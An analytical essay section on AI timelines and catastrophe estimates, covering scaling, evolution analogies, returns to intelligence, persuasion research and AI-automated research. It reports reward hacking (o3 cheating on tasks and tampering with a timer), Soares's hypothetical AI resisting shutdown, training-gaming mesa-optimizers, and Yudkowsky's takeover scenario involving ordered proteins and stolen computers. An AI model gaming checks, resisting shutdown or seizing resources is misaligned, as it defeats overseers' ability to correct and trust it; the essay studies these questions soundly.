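If AGI needs no secret idea, anyone with enough money can try to build it. When one company succeeds, the others also see that the spending pays off. Competitors may then cut back on safety work to avoid falling behind, which would raise conditional risk whatever year AGI arrived.

But if each generation of models costs many times more than the last, only a handful of companies will soon have "enough money" to take part. They also need huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make. Governments could monitor this kind of development far more easily than the cheap, brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. This advantage may end once a model is trained, because the finished model can be copied. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that a stolen model could run on a personal computer. Another replied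 that the largest models are too big to move around unnoticed and too expensive to run without a wealthy institution. Long chains of reasoning strengthen the second view, since a thief without many chips couldn't get the best performance from a stolen model.

Scaling should also bring gradual progress, so that people can study many weaker systems before a dangerous one exists. If so, the first AI to transform the economy might be only just intelligent enough to do it, which would make it a good kind to practise on. However, developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before training it, but not how dangerous it will be, and its abilities can still surprise them. Developers also choose how large a step to take. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and after a long pause a company could take an even bigger step. Many believers in scaling also expect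 AI to start automating AI research, which could end the gradual period at the time it is most useful.

### How people reacted to language models

The reader who started the LessWrong discussion was puzzled that so many people had raised their catastrophe estimates because timelines had shortened. Language models seemed to the reader safer than the AI people had feared, because they fall back on human wisdom by default, their reasoning is visible, and it is hard to see how one could suddenly improve itself. The reader asked whether others had taken this into account.

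Their answers went in several directions:

- One reader's catastrophe estimate rose. This person had expected that giving AI the ability to pursue goals would take elaborate engineering, and that only huge computing centres could run it. GPT-4 then turned out to be cheap to use, and hobbyists almost immediately built it into programs that pursued goals, including one whose assigned goal was to destroy humanity.
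- Another reader's timeline shortened and catastrophe estimate fell, because it now seemed likelier that machines would work out what we mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive us or escape. The shorter timeline still left this reader with a stronger sense of urgency and thoughts of retraining.
- A third agreed that learning to predict the world before learning to act in it is the safer order, and credited the alignment researcher Jan Leike with making the point forcefully. This reader nevertheless thought that things would probably not be fine.
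- A fourth had already changed their timeline after GPT-2, and saw GPT-4 mostly as confirmation.

The replies show that people can take the same news as a reason for more worry or for less, depending on what they had expected. The reader who became more worried had been counting on obstacles that language models removed, while the one who became less worried had been expecting something more alien. Only a few people chose to reply, so we can't tell how common each reaction was.

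Other people lowered their estimates because of how society reacted, a reason that doesn't depend on language models being safe. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, one contributor's estimate fell because AI risk had become a respectable subject, but it fell only moderately because timelines also looked shorter. Another forum user lowered theirs from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously.

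Among published researchers, Byrnes would probably react like the second LessWrong reader if he became convinced that language models could reach superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, moved the other way. He had thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from surpassing people. In 2023 he cut this to between 5 and 20 years and left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had concluded that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains, partly because many identical copies can each learn something different and share it all at once. This belief both shortened his timeline and raised his estimate of the risk, but it is about the advantages of digital minds, and a person could accept the scaling hypothesis without it.

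### Compared with what?

To test whether the scaling hypothesis is a shared cause, we can hold the date of AGI fixed and ask whether AGI would be more dangerous if scaling had produced it. The answer depends on what would have produced it otherwise. An AI with hand-written goals would be easier to check than a scaled-up network, so scaling should seem alarming by comparison. But few people who doubt scaling now expect hand-written AGI. They mostly expect another kind of learning system, which would be just as hard to inspect and might learn much less from human writing. Scaling could be safer than that kind of system.

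The scaling hypothesis leads people to expect AGI sooner. It also raises their estimate of catastrophe if they believe that heavy reinforcement learning will override what models learn from human writing, or that competition will leave no time to check the models. For someone who expects models to keep what they learned from human writing and the few companies involved to be closely watched, the hypothesis is a reason to think catastrophe is less likely once AGI arrives.

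## The comparison with biological evolution

Evolution is the only known process that has produced human-level intelligence, and people draw two conclusions about AI from it. One is that AGI may come fairly soon, because natural selection produced human minds even though it has no foresight, while engineers can plan ahead to some extent. The other is that AGI will probably be misaligned, because natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. The arguments rely on different features of evolution, so a person can accept either one and reject the other.

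### Why evolution might mean that AGI is near

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the timeline argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it wasn't extremely hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

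The roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued along these lines from the 1970s, compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom divide the argument from evolution into four steps. They accept the first, that evolution produced human intelligence, and are willing to grant the fourth, that people will build human-level AI before long if doing so is not extraordinarily difficult. The second step, that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce given that it did so, looks obvious but may be false, because Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. The third step, that what was not hard for evolution is not extraordinarily difficult for engineers, needs separate evidence about engineers, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations to work with.

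Comparing people with chimpanzees suggests a shorter timeline to AGI. Our last common ancestor with them lived about 6 million years ago, and nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, so the change from ape to human took about 1% of the time that nervous systems have existed. That left evolution little time to redesign the brain. If only a few changes separate a chimpanzee's mind from one that can do physics, an AI that matched a chimpanzee might be only a few changes away from AGI.

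But engineers can still take a long time to find a few changes, as with the missing ideas that intelligence might need. AI is also developing along a different route from the one animals took. A language model can write software but may lack a chimpanzee's ability to keep learning from experience, so nobody can say which stage of evolution it has reached.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used evolution to quantify the difficulty of building transformative AI, which is roughly AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Her "biological anchors" report forecast when such AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

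Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, explain that evolution was one of six biological frameworks in the report. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and calculated:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

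GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the evolution anchor is 18 orders of magnitude higher. Cotra meant it as a high-end estimate. She put a 10% probability on it being the right comparison and another 10% on transformative AI needing even more compute. The hypothesis she considered most likely, a roughly brain-sized network that learned from tasks lasting hours or days, had a median estimate of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

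Cotra had good reasons to think that engineers could do better than evolution. The size of an animal population depends on how much food there is, not on how many animals a search for intelligence needs. Luck also affects which animals survive, which makes selection noisy. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, took less computation than she estimates the world's animal brains perform in a second, yet AlphaStar can do much more than the jellyfish-like animals that had the first neurons.

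Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier. Their range works out to about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. They added that avoiding evolution's waste might reduce this by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. An AI system would also need an environment to evolve in. A contributor to the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* replied that the compute needed to simulate one hardly matters, because nobody will ever do a training run anywhere near that size. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment might work better than a realistic one.

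The evolution anchor had little effect on Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her report, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result. The forecast now looks too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Her figures implied effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Growing by 18 orders of magnitude would take 32 years at the first rate and about 18 years at the second. Neither rate is likely to last that long, but the gap shows that even a correct figure for evolution is little help in predicting dates without a good forecast of computing and algorithms.

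### Observers on lucky planets

Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever evolves human-level intelligence, anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. We were certain to find that intelligence had evolved here, whether that outcome is common or extremely rare, so we can't infer from it how likely the outcome was.

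The effect also means that the evolution anchor isn't an upper bound. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, an engineer who copied evolution might have to run it a million times, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the objection stands. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist. If intelligence evolves on every planet with life, there are a million times as many such observers as if it evolves on one in a million, so this assumption makes the odds that intelligence evolves easily about a million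 times higher. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the assumption can outweigh almost any evidence, which many people find hard to accept.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on that dispute. People and octopuses share a wormlike ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses, crows and elephants all developed memory, complex learning and tool use. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own lineage but not in others, so these cases suggest that evolving a crow's intelligence from a worm's isn't very hard. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from animals like these to people may be hard, or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system to build on.

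The timing of evolution also provides some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compared them to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among people who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time on average. Even a lock that would normally take a million years seems to take 15 or 20 minutes, so we can learn very little about how hard a step was from how quickly it succeeded.

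The timing of human evolution is some evidence of how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. Among planets that complete all *n* steps, the proportion that do so at least this early is therefore 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps but only 1% for twenty. Hard steps also tend to be spread out in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

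This weakens the chimpanzee argument but doesn't refute it. Engineers probably don't face a long series of nearly impossible problems between ape and human, but they might face one. Newer work gives the timeline argument more support. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), by the geomicrobiologist Dan Mills and his colleagues, proposes that there may have been no hard steps. Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* quotes Mills as saying that the transitions that led to people "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time". If he is right, step 2 is probably true. But this is a proposed alternative to Carter's model, and evolution could be easy on a planet yet take a lot of computation to copy.

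### Contraception and the goals of trained systems

The argument for misalignment starts from inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting those it shares with relatives. It runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' fitness.
2. It gave them desires for things such as food, sex and friendship, which usually led to more descendants, but no desire for fitness itself.
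3. When people became able to understand fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception.
4. Training an AI also selects for whatever scores well.
5. So a trained AI may acquire goals that merely went along with high scores, and abandon what its developers wanted once it has new options.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and his colleagues, gave this argument its usual technical form. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer. A system produced by training is a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to achieve an objective itself. In these terms, natural selection is a base optimizer and human beings are mesa-optimizers. Even if developers reward exactly the right behaviour, the system's own objective may differ from the training objective, because many objectives can lead to the same behaviour during training. The paper calls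 the task of making the two objectives match inner alignment. A system that had a different objective and understood its situation might even behave well to stop further training from changing that objective.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares added a claim about timing, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI will at some point become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Humans reached the moon although natural selection never favoured skill at rocket engineering, and an AI could likewise gain dangerous skills that nobody trained it to have. Soares thinks that when this happens, the AI's good behaviour will fail to carry over to the new fields.

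His explanation is that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of training push a system towards it, but nothing comparable pushes the system's goals towards ours. He imagines a company that trains its AI to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable, realizes that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals, and resists.

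Soares points out that people far outperform other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. He takes this as evidence that general intelligence can bring a sudden jump in capability. He doesn't think an AI has to redesign itself first, since people never did.

One commenter on the essay asked why an AI should become good at pursuing goals, such as avoiding shutdown, as early as it becomes good at science. Someone before the industrial revolution could have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so a society able to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but creating that much matter would take far more energy than we can harness. Similarly, an AI's abilities in science and self-preservation might rest on the same logic but emerge many years apart.

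In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use food to make the argument from evolution. Our ancestors needed energy, so selection gave them a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection rewarded would have struggled to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's desires to be just as hard to predict from its training, and they think a superintelligence with strange desires would create a future without people.

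Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments. His own approach is to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough for people to use their labour. This could be much easier than making an AI want exactly what people want. A system with odd tastes might still refuse to seize power, just as a person can love sweeteners and never steal them. The example of contraception shows that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss by enough to be catastrophic.

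### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison fails because evolution works on two levels. Selection changes genomes, and each genome produces a brain that learns over a lifetime. The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, so selection can influence an adult's goals only through things such as pleasure, pain and the way the brain learns. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, by contrast directly adjusts the weights that hold what the network has learned.

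Pope explains the human jump by the same two levels. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. In most animals, he says, all that learning is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. If even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, humans advanced so quickly because they began passing on some of what they had learned, which required no sudden improvement in individual brains.

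AI developers put most of their computation into training one large model, so they have no billion-fold waste of learning to remove. Researchers have tried two-level training, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner level. Later work found that removing nearly all of the inner level's computation made little difference.

Pope also rejects the contraception example. Modern people grow up in modern conditions and learn different values from ancient people, so he regards the two as separate training runs rather than one set of learned values carried into a new environment. This is only partly convincing, because people don't have to learn to like sweetness. Sweeteners still look like a case of an evolved desire producing new behaviour in a new environment.

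His explanation of culture also has a weakness. Shulman and Bostrom mention that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use, so some learning outlasts the individual in other species too. The explanation still needs a reason why human culture accumulates so much more. One possible explanation is a modest change in the brain, in which case it would again be possible for a small improvement to have very large effects.

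Pope concludes that if we understand why humans jumped ahead, and the same mechanism is absent from AI development, we shouldn't cite evolution in forecasts of AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection seems right about Pope's broadest claim, but a past case should still count for less when its cause is missing from AI.

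A more serious problem is that direct adjustment doesn't guarantee the right goals. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, but it does so to improve the system's behavior. If an honest model and a model whose only goal is high scores would give identical answers, training on those answers can't select between them. Hubinger and his colleagues make this their main point, and it holds whether or not evolution is a good comparison. METR's discovery that o3 cheated on programming tasks is better evidence for it than contraception is, because o3 is the kind of system in dispute.

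*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* offers a way to reconcile Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment carries over to new situations better than capability does, by tracing part of the disagreement to assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Pope's picture fits well when developers keep checking and correcting a system. A system that keeps learning by itself for months would be more like a brain, which natural selection can't change until the next generation. Continual learning could therefore weaken Pope's reply, although developers don't use it to train today's leading models. The author ends up mostly pessimistic.

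### Accepting one argument without the other

The two arguments share the fact that evolution produced human beings, but little else:

| Claim | Needed for early AGI? | Needed for misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth didn't need extraordinary luck | Yes | No |
| People can soon afford a search at least as effective as evolution's | Yes | No |
| Selection for a result need not create a desire for that result | No | Yes |
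| AI training is indirect enough to have the same problem | No | Yes |
| A small change in the brain separated people from other apes | No, but it helps | No, but it makes a sudden jump likelier |

The observer-selection objection affects timelines but not the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built. Someone who thinks intelligence evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck has less reason to expect AGI soon. But if AGI arrived in 2040 anyway, that luck would not make its training any better at instilling the right goals.

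Pope's reply has nearly the opposite effect. He considers evolution "shockingly inefficient" at increasing capability, which is a reason to think engineers can succeed with far less computation. A reader persuaded by him might keep a short timeline and lower their estimate of conditional risk. Yudkowsky accepts the risk argument, but he rejected Cotra's whole method of forecasting from biological quantities, partly because he expected new ideas to make her calculations irrelevant.

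The two arguments can conflict. The case for early AGI often relies on engineers being much better than blind selection, since they can plan ahead, design clean tests and notice dead ends. Those advantages should also help them instil the goals they want. The commenter who compared intelligence with matter and energy also pointed out that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one difference between AI and evolution. Anyone who emphasises foresight when discussing timelines but treats development as blind when discussing goals has to explain why foresight helps only with the first. A reasonable explanation is that developers can test whether a program solves a maths problem, but can't easily test why it behaves well.

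Many people accept both arguments because they think deep learning, like evolution, selects for good results without anyone designing the mind that produces them. If that is enough to create intelligence, AGI could come early, because nobody has to understand intelligence first. But without understanding the resulting mind, nobody can be sure what its goals are. For people who reason this way, both estimates rest on the belief that developers can build a mind without understanding it, which is close to the scaling hypothesis. Evolution was once the best evidence for that belief, but language models now provide more direct evidence. Someone who gave up the comparison with evolution today would therefore have little reason to change their timeline. They might have to lower their estimate of conditional risk, though, if contraception was their main reason for expecting misaligned goals.

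## The belief that greater intelligence brings great power

Some people also conclude from the comparison with chimpanzees that a modest gain in intelligence can bring an enormous gain in power. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the survival of chimpanzees now depends on what people decide. People with short timelines and high catastrophe estimates often believe that returns to intelligence are large, meaning that each increase in an agent's intelligence lets it achieve much more.

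The claim that greater intelligence brings great power covers two beliefs. One is that intelligence has high returns in research, meaning that a cleverer researcher discovers much more than a less clever one. The other is that it has high returns in the world, meaning that a cleverer agent usually gets its way when others oppose it. The first can be true without the second, since a physicist might make ten times as many discoveries as her colleagues and still lose arguments about the department's budget.

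The returns to intelligence in AI research affect timelines because AI already does some of the work of building better AI. If these returns are high, a slightly more intelligent system finds improvements that people and earlier systems missed, and AGI comes sooner. But if each new idea takes ten times as much thought as the last, a tenfold increase in thinking produces only one more idea.

Beliefs about how much power intelligence brings in the world affect estimates of the risk from advanced AI once it exists, but give no reason to change estimates of when it will arrive. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that damage from power-seeking AI would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. That estimate should be higher for someone who thinks the cleverer side wins most conflicts and lower for someone who thinks armies and money usually decide them.

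### Strong search and imperfect goals

Some people hold a related belief about optimisation, the search for options that rank high on some measure. They expect a powerful search to find solutions that no person would have thought of and to push an imperfectly stated goal to extremes.

Suppose a developer wants a faster program. An AI writes many candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest reading on a timer. The reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. One candidate in 1,000 tampers with the timer so that it reads zero. The rest take from 1 to 10 seconds, with every time equally likely.

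| Candidates tried | Average time of the fastest honest program | Chance that a cheat wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 seconds | 1% |
| 100 | 1.1 seconds | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 seconds | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.001 seconds | over 99.9% |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 gives the developer a much better program at little risk. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 barely improves the programs that do the task properly, and it makes a program that exploits the timer almost certain to win, because the search is now strong enough to find a flaw the timer already had.

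OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timer in much this way, so the problem is real. The harm depends on whether anyone notices. A reading of zero is easy to spot, and the developer can fix the timer and run the search again. A pessimist has to argue that stronger searches will find subtler flaws faster than people can repair them.

Belief in strong optimisation looks like a good candidate for a shared cause, because a search that can find a trick with a timer might also find a better way to train AI. But flawed proxies also hinder research. An AI searching for training methods that raise test scores may find ones that raise only the scores, which would bring AGI no closer. The belief therefore shortens timelines most for someone who thinks developers can measure an AI's abilities much more reliably than its goals. That seems plausible for maths and programming, but less so for research whose value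 takes years to become clear.

### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

Yudkowsky (2013) makes the fullest case for large returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He defines optimisation power as the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes, and intelligence as the ability to do this efficiently in many areas. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

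His central question is whether an AI that improved itself would gain enough from each improvement to keep the process going. He offers several reasons to expect high returns:

- Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were far harder than the last, the later step should have taken much longer.
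- Better algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. A gap of that size means scoring about 95% of the points in a match.
- Human minds leave a lot of room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

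He acknowledges that chess also provides evidence against his view. Each time the same program gets its computing power multiplied by the same factor, its rating rises by only a roughly fixed amount. He also doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though scientists published far more papers in the later period. He concludes that no single curve describes all these cases and asks researchers to model the causes behind each one.

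All of this is about returns in research. Yudkowsky lists a separate assumption that he needs to get from a very clever AI to a very powerful one. In his example, the AI works out how to predict protein shapes. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories.

DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, and no molecular factories have followed. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because AlphaFold wasn't built to make anything and designing a working machine is much harder than predicting a shape. But it shows that most of the practical work can remain after a research breakthrough.

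Yudkowsky thinks large returns make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand, since an AI with good goals could also achieve more. He doesn't treat them as bad in themselves. A belief in high returns in the world should therefore raise estimates of conditional risk mainly among people who already think misalignment is likely.

### Waiting for experiments and factories

People often assume without argument that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited, as *The Power of Intelligence* observes. One reason to doubt this is that thinking is only part of most projects. If *w* is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments or construction, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

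overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster if *w* is 10%, and only twice as fast if *w* is 50%.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that doubling the speed of astronomers' thoughts might just leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians, by contrast, need almost nothing except time to think. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so people can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a major telescope idle. The evidence is clever, but it applies only at human speeds. If researchers thought a million times faster, they would finish a year of thought in about 31 seconds and then have to wait for equipment, as astronomers do.

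He replies that a fast-thinking AI would put its effort into getting better equipment and would learn far more than people do from existing data. But he concedes that new instruments take longer to build than software takes to write, so an AI could still spend some time waiting.

Physical resources set a similar limit. An AI that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid this delay at first by improving its own code and by renting or stealing computers that already exist. The limit is therefore less reassuring if an AI can get what it needs without building it.

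### Chaos and control

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures today's conditions a thousand times more accurately can forecast about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Measuring a million times more accurately extends the original forecast by only about twenty days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes a version of this argument, in which greater precision takes exponentially more computation and prediction still fails beyond some horizon.

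If politics and war are chaotic in this way, even a very intelligent AI could not plan a takeover years in advance. But chaos limits long-range forecasts much more than it limits an agent that can keep correcting its course, since such an agent can often reach a goal without predicting the route. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will get there without knowing which turns your friend will take, because your friend will react to whatever happens on the way.

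### Power from tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea that intelligence is what matters, and distinguish it from power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, which Narayanan and Kapoor credit to knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another tool, so they think AI acting alone should be compared with people who use AI.

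Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue the opposite. People went from stone axes to computers without any improvement in their brains, so he expects much faster progress from an AI that can improve itself. The history of technology can't settle this, because it includes no case in which people's brains changed along with their tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry about AI into two steps, in which growing capability gives a system power and power leads to loss of control. They think people can stop the first step by limiting what AI systems can access. Many people who fear superintelligence consider that hopeless, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes both Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment is enough and their dismissal of superintelligence.

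The comparison with AI-assisted people assumes that the AI helping them is on their side. But if the most capable systems were all misaligned, people might lose their best tools when they most needed them. Limits on access would still help, but only if people imposed them before relying on those systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They said people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

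### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a non-political chat.

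| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, beat random members of the public by 3.6 points. AI beat the debaters by another 4.6 points, so persuasive ability can evidently improve beyond the level of the best people.

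But AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume, not from deeper insight into people. AI replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims again might add only about four points.

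The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6p for professional fundraisers, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

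This leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction largely untested. They had criticised an earlier study that asked people to give up £20, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving up £1 is an even smaller sacrifice. An AI that can shift someone's view of a policy by 13 points may still be unable to persuade a guard to hand over the keys. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it turned out to matter a great deal in text conversations.

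Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and that people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. A developer who trained an AI to be convincing would therefore be using a proxy much like the faulty timer. This is a problem for anyone planning to supervise AI by asking it to explain itself.

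### Forecasting and chess

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.41) between the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, and superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions meant to test judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered from databases. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that professional forecasters still did better than the bots in a separate tournament that ran from January to April 2026.

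In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander makes three rough estimates of how much further AI could go in forecasting by comparing it with past advances in forecasting and chess. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the comparison. He describes some of the arithmetic as napkin maths, and the estimates shouldn't carry much weight.

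An advantage of a few percentage points might still be worth a lot to an agent that can use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 54% of even bets has about a 99% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them. Such an advantage helps an investor more than an AI planning a takeover, which might not survive its first serious mistake.

Chess has more room above the human level. When Deep Blue won, a one-pawn handicap was enough for people to beat computers again. According to Alexander, the handicap needed has since grown to 2.4 pawns. A weaker player with enough extra material can still beat a stronger one, and in a conflict with AI, people would start with most of the resources, including the power stations and the armies. But chess has fixed rules, and an AI in the real world could look for moves that its opponents didn't know existed.

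Greater numbers don't always make up for lesser skill. In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that large groups combine their intelligence badly. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

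### One belief or two

The belief that greater intelligence brings large gains in research is separate from the belief that it brings great power over the world. Someone could think that AI will speed up research enormously but that governments will still be able to switch it off. The evidence on persuasion bears on how dangerous a misaligned AI would be, but it is not a reason to expect AGI sooner.

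The two beliefs usually go together because people infer both from human history. Humans became better at discovering things and also came to dominate other species, so people naturally picture intelligence as a single quantity that brings both discoveries and dominance. The link is partly justified, because humans gained much of their power from inventions. An AI that could not out-argue a government might still be able to design a weapon to use against it.

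Returns in research can therefore drive both short timelines and high catastrophe estimates, but only for someone who thinks an AI could turn discoveries into power before people could respond. Even if the arrival of AGI were fixed at 2040, that person would consider a more inventive AGI more dangerous. Someone who expects every invention to need years of testing and construction, in factories that people control, would have much less reason to think so. For them, news that AI had found a better training algorithm should shorten the timeline but leave conditional risk nearly unchanged.

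## The expectation that AI will automate AI research

A new training algorithm matters more if the AI that found it can use it to become a better researcher, because the next discovery may then come sooner. This feedback loop is a common reason both for expecting AGI early and for fearing it.

### From Good's machine to a growth rate

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress could still slow down with machines doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

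With current models, the loop would work like this:

1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The research improves AI software, meaning everything about a system except its hardware. The same chips can then run a more capable model, or more copies of the old one.
3. The improved systems do more research than the old ones did.
4. The easiest improvements are now gone, so the next one takes more work.

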